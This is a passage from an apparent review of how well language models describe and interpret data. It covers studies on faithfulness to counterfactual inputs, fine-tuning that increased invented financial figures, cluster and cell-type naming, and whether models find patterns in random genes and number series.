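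Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, as the judge model, rated the faithfulness of each output from 1 to 5. Outputs based on counterfactual inputs scored 0.049 points lower than those based on factual inputs, and outputs based on fictional inputs scored 0.030 lower. The researchers had expected a stronger effect. When DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview judged the same outputs, the counterfactual penalty was 0.177, more than three times as large.

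Kimi K3 is the more believable of the two judges. On 108 outputs that the researchers had scored by hand and not used to tune the judge's prompt, its agreement with them was 0.711, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while DeepSeek's was 0.350. But Kimi K3 scored factual outputs 0.35 points higher than the people did and counterfactual ones only 0.16 higher. The 0.19-point gap between these biases is about four times the penalty measured with its scores, so the true average effect could easily be zero.

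The researchers also counted outputs containing unsupported information. They grouped these by whether the writing model had itself classified the input as factual, fictional or counterfactual in a separate test. (The classifications were often wrong. The best model got 54.2% right and the small ones did little better than chance.)

| Size of writing model | Judge | Input classified as factual | As fictional | As counterfactual |
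|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Kimi K3 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Large | DeepSeek | 3.2% | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Medium | Kimi K3 | 1.3% | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| Medium | DeepSeek | 6.9% | 9.1% | 15.2% |
| Small | Kimi K3 | 3.6% | 12.8% | 7.2% |
| Small | DeepSeek | 13.0% | 15.7% | 15.9% |

Both judges counted fewer additions from larger models. Their counts differ on whether large models still add more when they treat the input as false. By Kimi K3's count, they do not. Kochelka and colleagues warn that these error labels are less stable than the scores.

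Individual cases still show that the conflict is real. One counterfactual input dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, but Meta's Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, which is historically correct but unfaithful to the input. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because he had not yet been born. Adding an instruction to treat every fact as authoritative, even if it seemed false, lowered the average score by only 0.012.

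The task was easier than interpretation because the models only had to restate a few facts, without searching a table or drawing a conclusion. They also ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning. The small average penalty is still reassuring for current large models. The remaining errors are a bad kind, though, because analysts often run an analysis to find out whether the familiar story is wrong, and a model that "corrects" a surprising result removes what they were looking for.

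### Fine-tuning that weakened restraint

Some organisations fine-tune a model, training it further on examples from their own field, in the hope of more reliable reports. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, found that fine-tuning made Mistral-7B, a small open model, less reliable. They trained one version on 1,000 examples of financial writing tasks, and another on the same examples plus 500 finance questions with answers and 2,000 calculation exercises. Both versions and the original then summarised 240 financial texts, a third of them excerpts from real annual reports.

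A program that searched for currency amounts flagged invented sums of money in 5.4% of the original model's summaries, 82.5% of those from the version trained on financial writing, and 90.8% of those from the version that also had calculation training. (The abstract gives 98% for the last version, but the tables give 90.8%.) The program sometimes flagged correct amounts copied from the source, so the cleanest comparison uses the 120 texts that contained no absolute amounts. For those texts, the original model invented a sum in 0.8% of summaries, compared with 96.7% and 90.0% for the fine-tuned versions.

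The invented figures were mostly stock phrases. "Operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of the first fine-tuned version's summaries, and "USD 1011 million" in half of the second's. In one input, NVIDIA's data centre revenue had risen 142%. The original model reported this correctly, but the first fine-tuned version gave growth of 13%, revenue of $1.3 billion and a fall in operating income, none of which came from the text.

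Poor arithmetic does not explain this. A version trained only on calculations came within 1% of the right answer on 16 of 50 test problems, up from zero for the original model. Li and Liu conclude that calculating well and leaving numbers out when there are none to report are separate abilities, and that their calculation exercises taught only the first. A control partly supports this conclusion. A version trained on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone had an invention rate of 64.6%, so the amount of training alone did not cause the rise to 90.8%. But that version also tended to repeat one sentence until it ran out of space, which left it less room to invent anything.

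The experiment shows that a model can learn what a financial summary usually contains and then include those details even when they are missing from the source. Fluent writing in the house style is therefore no evidence that a fine-tuned model has become more accurate. The obvious test is to give it inputs that lack the expected figures. The experiment used only one 7-billion-parameter model, trained largely on synthetic examples, so it is weak evidence of how larger models respond to careful fine-tuning.

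### Naming a group takes outside knowledge

Kochelka and colleagues could forbid outside knowledge because their models only had to restate facts. An interpretation has to go further. Suppose a cluster of research papers shares the terms "cortisol", "sleep" and "night shift". A good name for it might be "health effects of shift work", even if that phrase appears in none of the papers. A model needs knowledge of the field to find that name, and without it could only repeat the terms.

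A strict ban on adding facts also rules out reasonable inferences. In the Kochelka experiment, one input listed neurology as a man's field, and Google's Gemma 4 31B called him a neurologist. The judge model counted this as an error, since a person can work in a field without holding that job. That standard is defensible for restating a database, but few readers of a cluster description would object to the inference.

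A model can use outside knowledge in two ways. It can choose words for what the data show, as with the papers on shift work, where a reader can check the name against the papers. It can also add facts about the items that the data can neither confirm nor refute, as with the retired shoppers. The shop's model could call cluster B "older, high-spending customers" using only the table.

An outright ban on the second use would lose something as well, because a guess about why a group looks as it does can tell the analyst what to investigate next. One answer is to let the model make such guesses and mark them as hypotheses, with the missing evidence stated:

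> Customers in B may be close to retirement. The table has no column for employment, so this would need a survey.

This sentence is neither an answer nor an abstention, so scoring systems of the kind Kalai and colleagues propose cannot classify it. The researchers acknowledge that their three categories are too simple for hedged statements such as "I would guess".

Marking also has weaknesses. A cluster's name is too short to include "may", so a label like "Retired loyalists" presents a hypothesis as fact, and every later chart repeats it. Hedges also tend to disappear when someone summarises the text, as "was associated with" did in the gestational diabetes abstract. It is safer to base the name only on columns in the table and keep the hypotheses in a separate list. The model may still put a claim in the wrong place, but a reader can check the stated reason. For example, a reader can see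 in a few seconds whether the table has a column for employment, but cannot verify that the model was 75% sure.

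## How well do models describe clusters?

A model that names a cluster using only the columns in the table won't invent a job or a shopping habit, but it can still write a useless name. In the made-up shop, "People who have bought something" is true of everyone in cluster B, but also of everyone in A and C.

A good description is true of the cluster's members and untrue of most other items, and it does not make the difference sound bigger than it is. An analyst can check the first two conditions by counting. Suppose the shop tested three descriptions of B against its customer records and got these results, which are also made up:

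| Description of B | True of customers in B | True of customers in A and C | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has bought something | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Over 45 and spends more than 200 | 85% | 5% | 80 points |
| Spends more than 800 | 4% | 0% | 4 points |

The first description is too general and the third too narrow. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023) tests descriptions of text collections by comparing how often a statement is true of each collection. The count depends on readers agreeing on what the statement means. One of the paper's examples, "mentions people", may or may not be true of "I woke up this morning."

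Counting does not catch exaggeration. Mean spending is 95 in cluster C and 120 in A. Calling them "budget shoppers" and "regular spenders" might pass the count while making a gap of 25 sound like two kinds of customer. Giving the figures in the description mostly solves this, because readers can then judge the gap for themselves. (Whether such a gap could be pure chance is a matter for the next section.)

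### Why vague descriptions score well

Balakrishnan, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *COMPREHEND*, turned the first two conditions into scores for clusters of prompts, the requests that people type into chatbots. Their entailment score is the percentage of a description's information that a member of the cluster supports. They compute it for two randomly chosen members and report the average and the minimum, because a low minimum shows that the description fits only part of the cluster.

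If entailment were the only measure, a method could score very well by vaguely describing every cluster as "Solving a problem". The researchers therefore added scores for informativeness and specificity. Informativeness is the percentage of a member's important information that the description keeps. Specificity is the entailment for members minus the entailment for a similar prompt outside the cluster.

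They tested this on 256 prompts from WildBench, a collection of real user queries, with GPT-5.4 mini as the judge. EvalTree, an existing method that splits the collection repeatedly and gives each part a short label, scored 22.6 on entailment and 16.3 on informativeness, while their own method scored 41.7 and 39.1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the descriptions for both methods.

The new method pairs the two most similar prompts and asks the model for a request that includes only what both have in common. It then pairs the resulting requests and repeats the process until one is left. In one example, the first prompt asked for a small neural network and the second asked for a longer abstract about detecting network intrusions. The shared description was a request for a technical document on how neural networks are structured. A description that joined the two requests would have been false of both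 prompts.

EvalTree's labels were shorter and usually more general than the other method's, but cluster members supported less of their content. The two methods also group the prompts differently, so the other method's advantage may come partly from better groups rather than better wording. Even with the better method, a cluster member supported less than half of a description's content on average.

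### Describing groups of rows

The most detailed evidence on tables of numbers comes from the LangLasso study by Buchmüller and colleagues, published in January 2026. LangLasso gives GPT-5 mini information about the points the user has circled and about all the others, so every request includes a comparison. The model writes a short summary and three to five bullet points, in under 200 words. The researchers compared the three inputs described earlier (computed statistics, a 20% sample of the rows, and all the rows) on four datasets.

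| Dataset | Items | Attributes | Known or earlier grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penguins | 333 | 6 | 3 species |
| Bank customers | 11,162 | 18 | Opened a deposit or did not |
| Foods | 7,499 | 12 | 7 clusters |
| Shop customers | 2,212 | 31 | 4 clusters |

The penguins were the easy case because body size and bill shape largely separate the species. The descriptions from all three inputs identified the right main features, such as the heavy bodies and long flippers of the Gentoo penguins. One cluster contained Adelie penguins from three islands in roughly equal numbers. Only the description written from statistics reported this even split, while the other two mentioned variability in general.

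The model did not notice from any of the three inputs that another cluster mixed several species. With statistics it wrote of "broad variability", and with the sample it called the group a "mixed set". A mixture is hard to detect from a mean and standard deviation, which look much the same for one varied species as for two different ones. The model may not have been given the species, as the six attributes seem to be island, sex and four body measurements. If so, no reader of the same input could have named the species with confidence, but the model could still have warned that the group might not be a single type. An analyst who wants such a warning would need to supply something that shows mixtures, such as a histogram.

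The loss from sampling is clearest in the bank data. The description based on statistics gave a mean balance of €1,804 for customers who had opened a deposit and €1,280 for the others. It also reported that customers without a housing loan opened deposits more often than those with one (57% against 36.6%), a pattern missing from the description based on a sample. Both descriptions left out age, which a person analysing the same data had examined.

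The researchers then selected one distinct cluster of bank customers and ran the request three times with the statistics and three times with the sample, since the full table was too long for the model. With the statistics, the model reported the same figures every time, including balances of €780.82 inside the cluster and €1,612.26 outside it. With the sample, one of the three descriptions omitted balance, although balance clearly separated the cluster from the other customers. The model also reported a value of −1 for the "pdays" column when given the sample, but the column's true mean was 0.36.

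The column in that last error records the days since the bank last contacted a customer in an earlier campaign, with −1 as a code for customers it had never contacted. A mean as low as 0.36 implies that almost everyone in the cluster had the code, so the model had probably reported the most common value as if it were the average. The 0.36 matches the computed results, but it isn't a meaningful description of the customers because it averages a code with numbers of days. Precomputed statistics protect against bad arithmetic, but someone still has to decide which statistics make sense.

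The model copied figures consistently across the three trials, but it did not always choose the same things to report. Higher education, for instance, appeared only once in the descriptions of deposit holders. Three trials are also too few to detect occasional changes reliably. If a figure changed in one run out of five, three trials would miss the change about half the time.

General knowledge helped the model describe the foods. It grouped calcium with sodium and fat with saturated fat on its own, and described one cluster as higher in "mineral and fat-related values". For the shop's customers, the model picked out mostly the same features from all three inputs, but its descriptions differed in precision. One cluster had a mean income of about 75,000 against 45,000 and spending of 1,385 against 388. Given the full rows, the model wrote "many high-income couples without children", which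 is true but doesn't show how large the gap was.

The researchers themselves compared the texts with the data, used only one model and did not test the texts on readers. For three of the datasets, the human analysis they used for comparison was a notebook on Kaggle, a website where people share datasets and code. The results are good evidence that statistics are a better input than a sample of rows, but they give no error rate because the researchers did not count errors.

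Raw rows may cause trouble because they have many columns. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) varied the number of columns across 31 datasets while holding the information fixed, and of the nine methods tested, only the language model became less accurate as columns were added. The task was prediction rather than description, but a model reading rows from the shop dataset in LangLasso also has to keep track of 31 columns.

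### Supplied groups and inferred groups

In LangLasso, a person chose the group, but a model can also form the groups itself, and the evidence on how well this works is mixed. *Large Language Models as Universal Predictors?* (2025) compared groupings based on language models with ordinary clustering on three small tables. It used the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when items are much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. On two interlocking crescents of points, the best conventional method scored 0.72 and GPT-4o scored 0.06. On a table of mall customers, a GPT-5 configuration scored 0.42 against 0.41 for the best conventional method, although the paper concludes that the conventional methods did better on all three tables.

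The May 2026 bibliometric study by Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez tested the same division of labour on scientific literature. They took 100 published reviews, extracted each one's search query and the cluster descriptions its authors wrote, and reran the query to rebuild the collection of papers. The median collection had 492 papers and five clusters. The Louvain algorithm then grouped the papers, either by the references they shared or by direct citations between them. Six pipelines wrote descriptions of the clusters, each leaving the model less to decide than the one before.

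To score the descriptions, the researchers assigned each paper to the description closest in meaning to its title and abstract. They then compared these groups with the Louvain clusters using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for a match no better than chance. The table gives medians.

| What the model received | Match with shared-reference clusters | Match with citation clusters | Silhouette (shared references) |
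|---|---|---|---|
| Search query only | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.028 |
| Query and all papers | 0.076 | 0.133 | 0.040 |
| The same, choosing key papers first | 0.077 | 0.155 | 0.037 |
| Papers already sorted into clusters | 0.183 | 0.325 | 0.040 |
| The same, choosing key papers first | 0.150 | 0.298 | 0.035 |
| Top ten papers from each cluster | 0.161 | 0.333 | 0.038 |
| Human descriptions from the reviews | 0.046 | not available | 0.026 |

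Giving a model the clusters roughly doubled the match, while giving it the whole collection barely helped if it still had to form the groups itself. This held for both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on a subset of 20 reviews, and when the prompt or the number of papers changed. Models described clusters built on shared references best when given all their papers, probably because a broad theme is spread across many of them. For citation clusters, ten central papers were enough.

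Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez conclude that models are better at describing clusters than at inferring them. The design of the test partly explains this result. The pipelines that did well had been given the clusters used as the answer key, whereas a model that found a different but sensible grouping would score badly. On silhouette scores, which don't depend on the answer key, a model that grouped the papers itself did as well as one that was given the clusters. All of the silhouette scores are close to zero, so none of the groupings separated the papers sharply by topic.

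A better reason for supplying the clusters is that anyone can check them by rerunning the algorithm to see which papers belong together and why, which isn't possible when the grouping exists only in a model's answer.

The query-only pipeline also produced the unreliable references described in the first section, despite an instruction in its prompt not to invent any if uncertain. The other pipelines had to cite papers by number from a supplied list, which makes an invented reference easy to detect.

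Two people also compared the descriptions for five of the reviews, 25 descriptions per pipeline. They preferred those based on the top ten papers. They ranked the original human descriptions below the pipelines that had received clusters and above the query-only one, which they marked down for its references. The prompt for the top-ten pipeline also included instructions to emphasize what made each cluster distinctive and to avoid distinctions the papers did not support. Those instructions may have contributed to its success, along with the choice of papers.

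### Names that fit without separating

Human ratings of cluster names can be very high. Bluesky, a social network, publishes the labels that its moderation service attaches to posts, such as "threat" or "rude". In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) clustered the posts under each label and had Qwen3-VL-32B, an open-weight model that reads text and images, name the clusters. Automating the naming spared people from reading large amounts of disturbing material.

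The model summarised sampled posts in batches of 32 and merged the summaries into a description of one or two sentences. It then named all the clusters under a label in a single request, which told it to make the names contrast. The researchers note that names otherwise tend to repeat the same generic phrases.

Three raters scored how well 31 of the names fitted their clusters, from 1 to 5. The mean was 4.58, 92.5% of the ratings were 4 or 5, and none was below 3. But each rater saw only the name, the model's own summary and up to ten posts from the cluster. This tests whether the name fits the cluster's posts, with a hint from the summary, but not whether it distinguishes them from other posts. Clusters under "threat" included "Anti-Trump death wishes", "Broad political murder fantasies" and "Cross-party political violence". A rater who saw ten posts from the first might have accepted any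 of the three names.

The clusters also left out many posts, because the algorithm, HDBSCAN, treats items in sparse regions as noise. It excluded 20.5% of the "threat" posts and 49.2% of the "rude" ones. A general claim about "rude" posts would therefore rest on only about half of them, and could easily overstate the result even when every cluster name is accurate.

Still, a good cluster name can reveal something the original label hides. Within the "self-harm" category, one cluster contained an 1863 photograph of an enslaved man's scarred back, which people had posted to protest against the erasure of slavery from history. The service had apparently classified the scars without the context.

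Other reviewers have been less satisfied. For *Topical Shifts in the Dark Web* (2026), two people compared every topic label written by a Llama model with the keywords behind it. They corrected several labels that were too broad or ambiguous, and others included leftover phrases such as "Here is the topic label".

*Reasoning-Based Refinement of Unsupervised Text Clusters with LLMs* (Islam, 2026) used GPT-4o to repair clusters as well as name them. The data were posts about veganism, 20,000 from X and 1,752 from Bluesky. For each cluster, the model summarised the five posts nearest the centre and then judged whether those posts supported the summary. Clusters that failed were discarded, and a separate program merged those with very similar summaries. One rejected cluster mixed advice on folic acid for pregnant women with angry exchanges about animal abuse.

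The check used the same five posts as the summary, so it can detect a cluster with a muddled centre but not one that is coherent only at its centre. On X, posts within the refined clusters were not significantly more alike than posts within the original clusters (p = 0.48).

Finally, GPT-4o assigned one of the resulting labels to each post, and two experts judged whether the label fitted. On samples of 500 posts from each network, they accepted 78.4% of the labels on X and 89.8% on Bluesky. TopicGPT, an earlier method that also uses a language model, reached 72.8% and 68.4%. These figures measure how well the model sorted posts into existing categories, which is a different task from describing a cluster.

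The errors on X show how vague real labels can be. One label, "veganism impacts, challenges, and discussions", could describe almost any post in the collection. It overlapped with the labels for advocacy, lifestyle and ethics, and short personal posts ended up under the wrong label.

### Broad types and fine types in cell biology

Cell biology is a harder test because experts have already named the groups. Biologists measure which genes are active in each cell, cluster the cells, and identify each cluster's cell type from its marker genes, which are more active in that cluster than in the others. The data don't include the cell type names, so a model has to supply them from what it learned in training.

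In *CellTypeAgent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the language model suggests three likely cell types from the marker genes, and a program makes the final choice. The program looks up the marker genes in CellxGene, a database of measurements from over 41 million cells, and picks the candidate in which these genes are most active on average.

In a sample of human fat tissue, the correct label for one cluster was pericytes, cells that wrap around small blood vessels. Using the model alone gave the label fibroblast, a connective-tissue cell. The database alone gave similar values for pericytes, muscle cells and the broader class of mural cells, and led to the wrong label. Combining the two gave the correct label, because the model's three suggestions included pericytes but not muscle cells or mural cells.

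Across nine datasets with 303 cell types, the model and database together matched the original studies' labels more often than either did alone. The gain was larger for weaker models, and all the GPT models dated from 2024, so it may well be smaller with current models. The database can't correct a cluster's label if the model's suggestions don't include the true type. Adding passages from published papers to the prompt made results worse, because the models relied on the supplied text instead of what they had learned in training.

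Models describe clusters less well at finer detail. In *Benchmarking cell type annotation in spatial transcriptomics*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used two algorithms, Leiden and BANKSY, to cluster the cells in four datasets that record each cell's position in the tissue. They gave GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the top ten marker genes of each cluster and asked them to name the cell type. GPT-4o then scored each name against the experts' label, giving 2 points for a perfect match, 1 for a partial match and 0 for none.

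| Tissue | Clustering | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse kidney | Leiden | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Mouse kidney | BANKSY | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Human lymph node with cancer | Leiden | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Human lymph node with cancer | BANKSY | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Developing axolotl brain | Leiden | 0.62 | 0.32 |

Unless the researchers rescaled the averages, even the best one is below the score for a partial match. Both models usually found the right broad family. For instance, they recognised three kinds of kidney cell as cells of the proximal tubule (a part of the kidney's filtering units), but often gave all three that same name, which is correct but doesn't show how they differ.

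In the lymph node, both models often labelled immune, connective-tissue and plasma cells as "B cells". Both also called cells from the choroid plexus, which makes brain fluid, "erythroid cells", a type of blood cell. GPT-4o called injured kidney cells "hepatocytes", which are liver cells.

Some of these errors come from the clustering rather than the models. When a cluster mixes several of the experts' types, any single name is wrong for some of its cells. The choice of clustering algorithm also changed which model did best. (Clusters can also change when an analyst reruns the same algorithm, which a later section covers.) GPT-4o graded both its own names and Claude's, so small differences between their scores mean little. The researchers recommend such models for a first pass at annotation, and the evidence supports that for tissues with well-known, distinct cell types.

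### Agreement with a human description

Many evaluations score a model on how similar its text is to what a person wrote. In the bibliometric study, every pipeline scored above 0.8 on BERTScore, which compares two texts by the meaning of their words and has a maximum of 1. These scores don't prove that models describe clusters well, because they include the score of the query-only pipeline, which was given no papers.

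Two paragraphs of academic prose about the same field share much of their meaning even when they describe different clusters, so a similarity score is poor at detecting a false detail in one of them. For example, "Cluster A is the youngest group" and "Cluster C is the youngest group" are nearly identical sentences, but only the first is true for the shop.

*ProxAnn* (2025) discusses a measure that checks whether a language model and a topic model (a program that finds themes in text) choose similar keywords for documents. The language model's keywords matched human ones well on one of two datasets, but the measure also fails to show whether the documents in a topic belong together.

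The human description is also only one of several possible answers. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) points out that a short sentence often can't capture every difference between two groups, so several descriptions may be plausible. *Objectifying the Subjective* (2025) found that people interpreted four topics (students, freedom, women and Russia) in different ways, while a GPT model gave all four the same coherence rating. A description that differs from the published one may therefore be just as good. In the bibliometric study, the human descriptions matched the Louvain clusters worst, partly because they described the original clusters and not the ones the researchers rebuilt.

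Checking a description against the items avoids both problems. A stricter version of the Bluesky test would mix posts from a cluster with posts from its nearest neighbour, hide the model's summary, and ask raters which posts the name fits. A name such as "Broad political murder fantasies" would then score lower each time a rater matched it to a post from the neighbouring cluster.

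## Do models find meaning in noise?

A name can fit every item in a cluster even though the cluster means nothing. Suppose the shop's spending figures were random numbers spread evenly from 0 to 100. K-means with three clusters would split that range into thirds, with average spending of about 17, 50 and 83. A model given these averages would probably describe low, medium and high spenders. That description matches the table, and a count would show that it fits the customers, because the algorithm formed the clusters from the same column that the description uses. But the shop does not have three kinds of customer. Someone who spends 34 is more like a person in the next cluster who spends 33 than like most people in their own.

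Researchers can check for this problem by clustering artificial data that contain no groups and comparing the results with those from the real data. *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression* (2019) ran this test after an earlier study had sorted patients with depression into four biological types without it. In a new sample of patients, three clusters scored best on two common measures of cluster quality. The researchers then clustered data simulated from a single bell-shaped distribution. On one measure, 45% of the simulated datasets scored at least as well as the patient data, and on the other, 19% did. The patients may therefore have formed one continuous group.

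A good score proves little without such a comparison. *Biclustering reveals potential knee OA phenotypes in exploratory analyses*, a study of knee osteoarthritis, used SigClust, a procedure that relies on a cluster index, which is the variation inside the clusters divided by the total variation. Low values mean tight clusters. The index for the evenly spread spending figures is one ninth, or 0.11, which looks impressive but results only from cutting a line into three pieces. SigClust therefore tests whether the real index is lower than the index for simulated data without clusters.

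A model given only a table of averages has nothing to compare them with. It might do better when it has information about the items themselves, and biologists have tested this with genes.

### Naming random sets of genes

Many experiments produce lists of genes that become active together, and biologists then try to work out what function the genes share. Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function*, gave this task to five language models. They prompted each model for an analysis, a short name for the main biological process, and a confidence score from 0 to 1. They also told it to answer "System of unrelated proteins" with a score of 0.00 if it found no prominent process.

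The researchers took 100 gene sets from the Gene Ontology, a database where curators record the functions of genes. They made two more versions of each set, one with half of its genes drawn at random and one with all of them drawn at random. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 gave a confidence score of zero to 87% of the fully random sets. GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Mixtral gave lower scores to random genes, but the scores were often still high. Llama 2 70B's scores did not fall significantly.

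The journal version, Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues (2025), compares this with enrichment analysis, the usual statistical method, which tests whether a gene list overlaps with a known set more than chance would explain. Enrichment analysis found nothing in 73% of the random sets, so it had more false positives than GPT-4. The preprint, which used a different enrichment program, gives 85%. Enrichment analysis also found significant functions in nearly all the half-random sets, which the researchers describe as less conservative than GPT-4. That criticism seems unfair, since half of a real gene set is a real signal.

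A model's refusals are useful only if it refuses the right cases. GPT-4 gave 96% of the genuine gene sets at least medium confidence, so it rarely refused those. On 300 gene clusters from real experiments, it named 135 and declined to name the other 165, and nobody knows how many of those 165 were meaningless. Enrichment analysis found at least one significant function for 229 of the 300.

Four scientists also checked GPT-4's explanations for 20 of the experimental clusters. They counted a sentence as verified only if they found evidence for every fact in it, and stopped searching after about ten minutes per statement. They verified 354 of the 403 sentences (88%). Of the other 49, 15 put a gene in the wrong category and 34 were speculative. For example, GPT-4 wrote that the gene WDTC1 helps regulate cell division and cell death, but its known role is in the formation of fat tissue. A separate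 GPT-4 program then searched for papers to support the text. Judging by titles and abstracts, 106 of the 489 citations it returned (22%) did not support their sentences.

The 88% figure measures factuality, so it is weaker evidence for the names than it seems. A model could write an accurate sentence about each of twenty random genes without giving any reason to think that the genes belong together.

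### Confidence that hardly falls

Two years later, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An embedding-based framework enables statistical testing of gene-set function hypotheses*, got a much less reassuring result from a modified version of the same program. It used GPT-4o and returned up to five possible functions for each gene list, each with a confidence score. The researchers replaced the genes in 4,146 Gene Ontology sets with random ones in steps of 5%, until none of the originals remained. GPT-4o's average confidence fell from 0.75 for the true sets to 0.69 for the fully random ones.

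They compared these scores with a statistical test of their own. An embedding model turns texts into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The researchers used one to measure how similar the description of each human gene was to the description of each function that GPT-4o proposed. A function passed if the genes on the gene list were significantly more similar to it than other genes were (p < 0.05) and the difference was large enough. For a randomly chosen gene from the list and one from outside it, the chance that the listed gene was more similar to the function had to exceed the chance that it was less similar by at least 14.7 percentage points.

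When the genes were the true ones, 83.2% of the proposed functions passed, compared with 43.2% when half of the genes were replaced and 6.4% when all of them were. For a set of genes that organise the junctions between nerve cells, GPT-4o proposed "Synapse Formation and Plasticity" with a confidence of 0.85, which passed easily. When every gene was replaced, GPT-4o still proposed five functions with scores between 0.50 and 0.70, but none passed.

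The test can misjudge whether a proposed function is correct. It rejected 17% of the functions proposed for genuine sets, some of which were probably vague rather than wrong. A threshold of 0.05 also lets through about one in twenty by chance, and that figure should be higher here because GPT-4o saw the genes before proposing functions for them. A pass rate of 6.4% is therefore about as low as anyone could expect, and the test clearly tracks the loss of signal far better than the confidence scores do.

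### Why the two studies disagree

The 87% from Hu and colleagues is a refusal rate, while the 0.69 from Tan and colleagues is the average score given with proposed functions. Hu and colleagues' prompt assigned every refusal a score of exactly zero. No such rule applied once a model had proposed a function, and GPT-4o's scores bunched around familiar values such as 0.70 and 0.75.

The article's main text does not include the updated prompt, which would show whether GPT-4o was allowed to refuse, but the number of answers shows that it very rarely did. Five functions for each of 4,146 sets makes 20,730, and GPT-4o supplied at least 20,548 of them, or 99%, at every level of contamination, including 100%. If it had refused 87% of the random sets, about 3,600 sets would have had at most one entry instead of five.

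Asking for several functions probably matters as well. Any fifty random genes will include a few that affect the immune system and a few that affect cell growth, so a model can fill a list of five with functions that are true of some of the genes. When the prompt asks for one process that most of the genes share, the lack of one is easier to notice. The two studies also used different models, and neither compared both prompts on the same model, so the separate effects of the model, the request for five functions and the option to refuse are unknown. Tan and colleagues' result shows that a confidence score detects noise poorly when the model always supplies an answer, but it does not overturn the finding that GPT-4 refused most random sets when the prompt allowed it to.

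### Patterns in random numbers

A simpler experiment did isolate the effect of permission. *The Idola Tribus of AI* (Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from Francis Bacon's term for the human habit of assuming more order in the world than there is. The researchers prepared 724 series of whole numbers. Some followed a rule, such as adding the same amount each time; some followed a rule except for one number that was off by 1; and some were random. Five models received the first five numbers of each series and had to explain its regularity in a sentence. OpenAI's o3 then judged whether each explanation was right.

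The original prompt was worded as if a regularity existed. The second version added that if the model found no significant regularity, "you may respond that it is a random series". The table gives the share of the 100 random series that each model called random.

| Model | Original prompt | Prompt that allowed "random" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5% | 83% |
| o3 | 28% | 87% |
| o4-mini | 14% | 93% |
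| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0% | 86% |
| Average | 12.8% | 75.8% |

Adding one sentence changed the behaviour of four of the five models. On series that really followed a rule, average success stayed at 100% for those with a constant difference and rose slightly for the other two kinds. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed, much like the models in the earlier section that ignored instructions to skip uncertain questions.

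Under the original prompt, o3 often wrote explanations that it did not accept itself. It offered a pattern for 72 of the random series, and as the judge it later rejected 48 of those 72. Some of the models' rejected ideas drew on atomic numbers, tarot cards and telephone country codes. With permission to answer "random", o3's rejected explanations dropped to 6. At least part of the problem, then, was the pressure to answer, since the model could detect most of the bad patterns when asked to check them. (Having o3 judge everything is also a weakness of the study, though it did best among the candidate judges in a small trial.)

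The models had more trouble with near-patterns such as 8, 10, 10, 11, 12, which a person would probably see as a count upwards with one mistake. Even with the second prompt, they gave an acceptable answer for only 45% to 54% of these series on average, depending on the type of rule, although "random" counted as acceptable. For one type, o4-mini called 59% of the series random. An interpreter that did this with real data would discard weak but genuine patterns along with the noise, which is a drawback of letting a model answer that it sees no pattern.

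Allowing weak models to answer "NA" is not enough on its own to stop them from making up answers. In the test with invented microbes in *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, GPT-5 answered "NA" for 97.5% of the species and Grok 4 for 96.0%, but the weakest model nearly always made something up.

### Larger groups and suspicious emails

In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) compared nine models with about 100 people on each of three psychology tasks to test whether models see false patterns more readily than people do.

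In one task, participants read 39 statements about animals from two groups and chose a teammate from either group. The larger group had 18 good deeds and 8 bad ones, and the smaller had 9 and 4, so the proportion of good deeds was the same in both. Another task had the same design, but with good and bad news about two companies, and participants chose one to invest in. In the third, participants rated how far two events might be connected on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (a great deal), with 4 meaning uncertain. In one scenario, the number of emails between your boss and a colleague jumps the day before a meeting where you learn that you didn't get a promotion.

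| | Chose smaller animal group | Chose smaller company | Rating of the connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46% | 40% | 4.34 |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 21% | 5.89 |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 9% | 5.54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 43% | 6.24 |
| Average of nine models | 15% | 31% | 5.37 |

The researchers interpret a preference for the larger group as a false link between size and goodness. But the preference could also be reasonable, because 18 good deeds out of 26 is stronger evidence that a group is good than 9 out of 13, and the prompt told participants to go by their general impression. To test this, the researchers gave four models a larger group that was slightly worse (16 good deeds and 8 bad, against 9 and 4), and the models still mostly chose it. This only partly rules out the second explanation, because the two groups were almost equally good (67% against 69%). When the groups were the same size and the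 gap was wide (54% against 69%), all four models usually chose the better group.

The ratings are harder to excuse, because GPT-5.2 rated a coincidence almost as highly as a proven connection. Four models rated the scenarios again with added evidence. When the order of events was evidence against a connection, ratings averaged about 2.6. With direct proof, such as records showing that the colleague had influenced the promotion committee, GPT-5.2 averaged 6.98, compared with 6.24 on the original, ambiguous version. Prompting models to reason step by step reduced the ratings, but they stayed 11% above the human average.

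None of these results show what models would do if they were free to report no difference. The two choice tasks required models to pick an option, and the researchers excluded replies that did not, which were at most 6 of a model's 100. The email scenario is closer to interpretation, where a reader knows that two things happened together but is not told why.

### Shuffled columns and harmless changes

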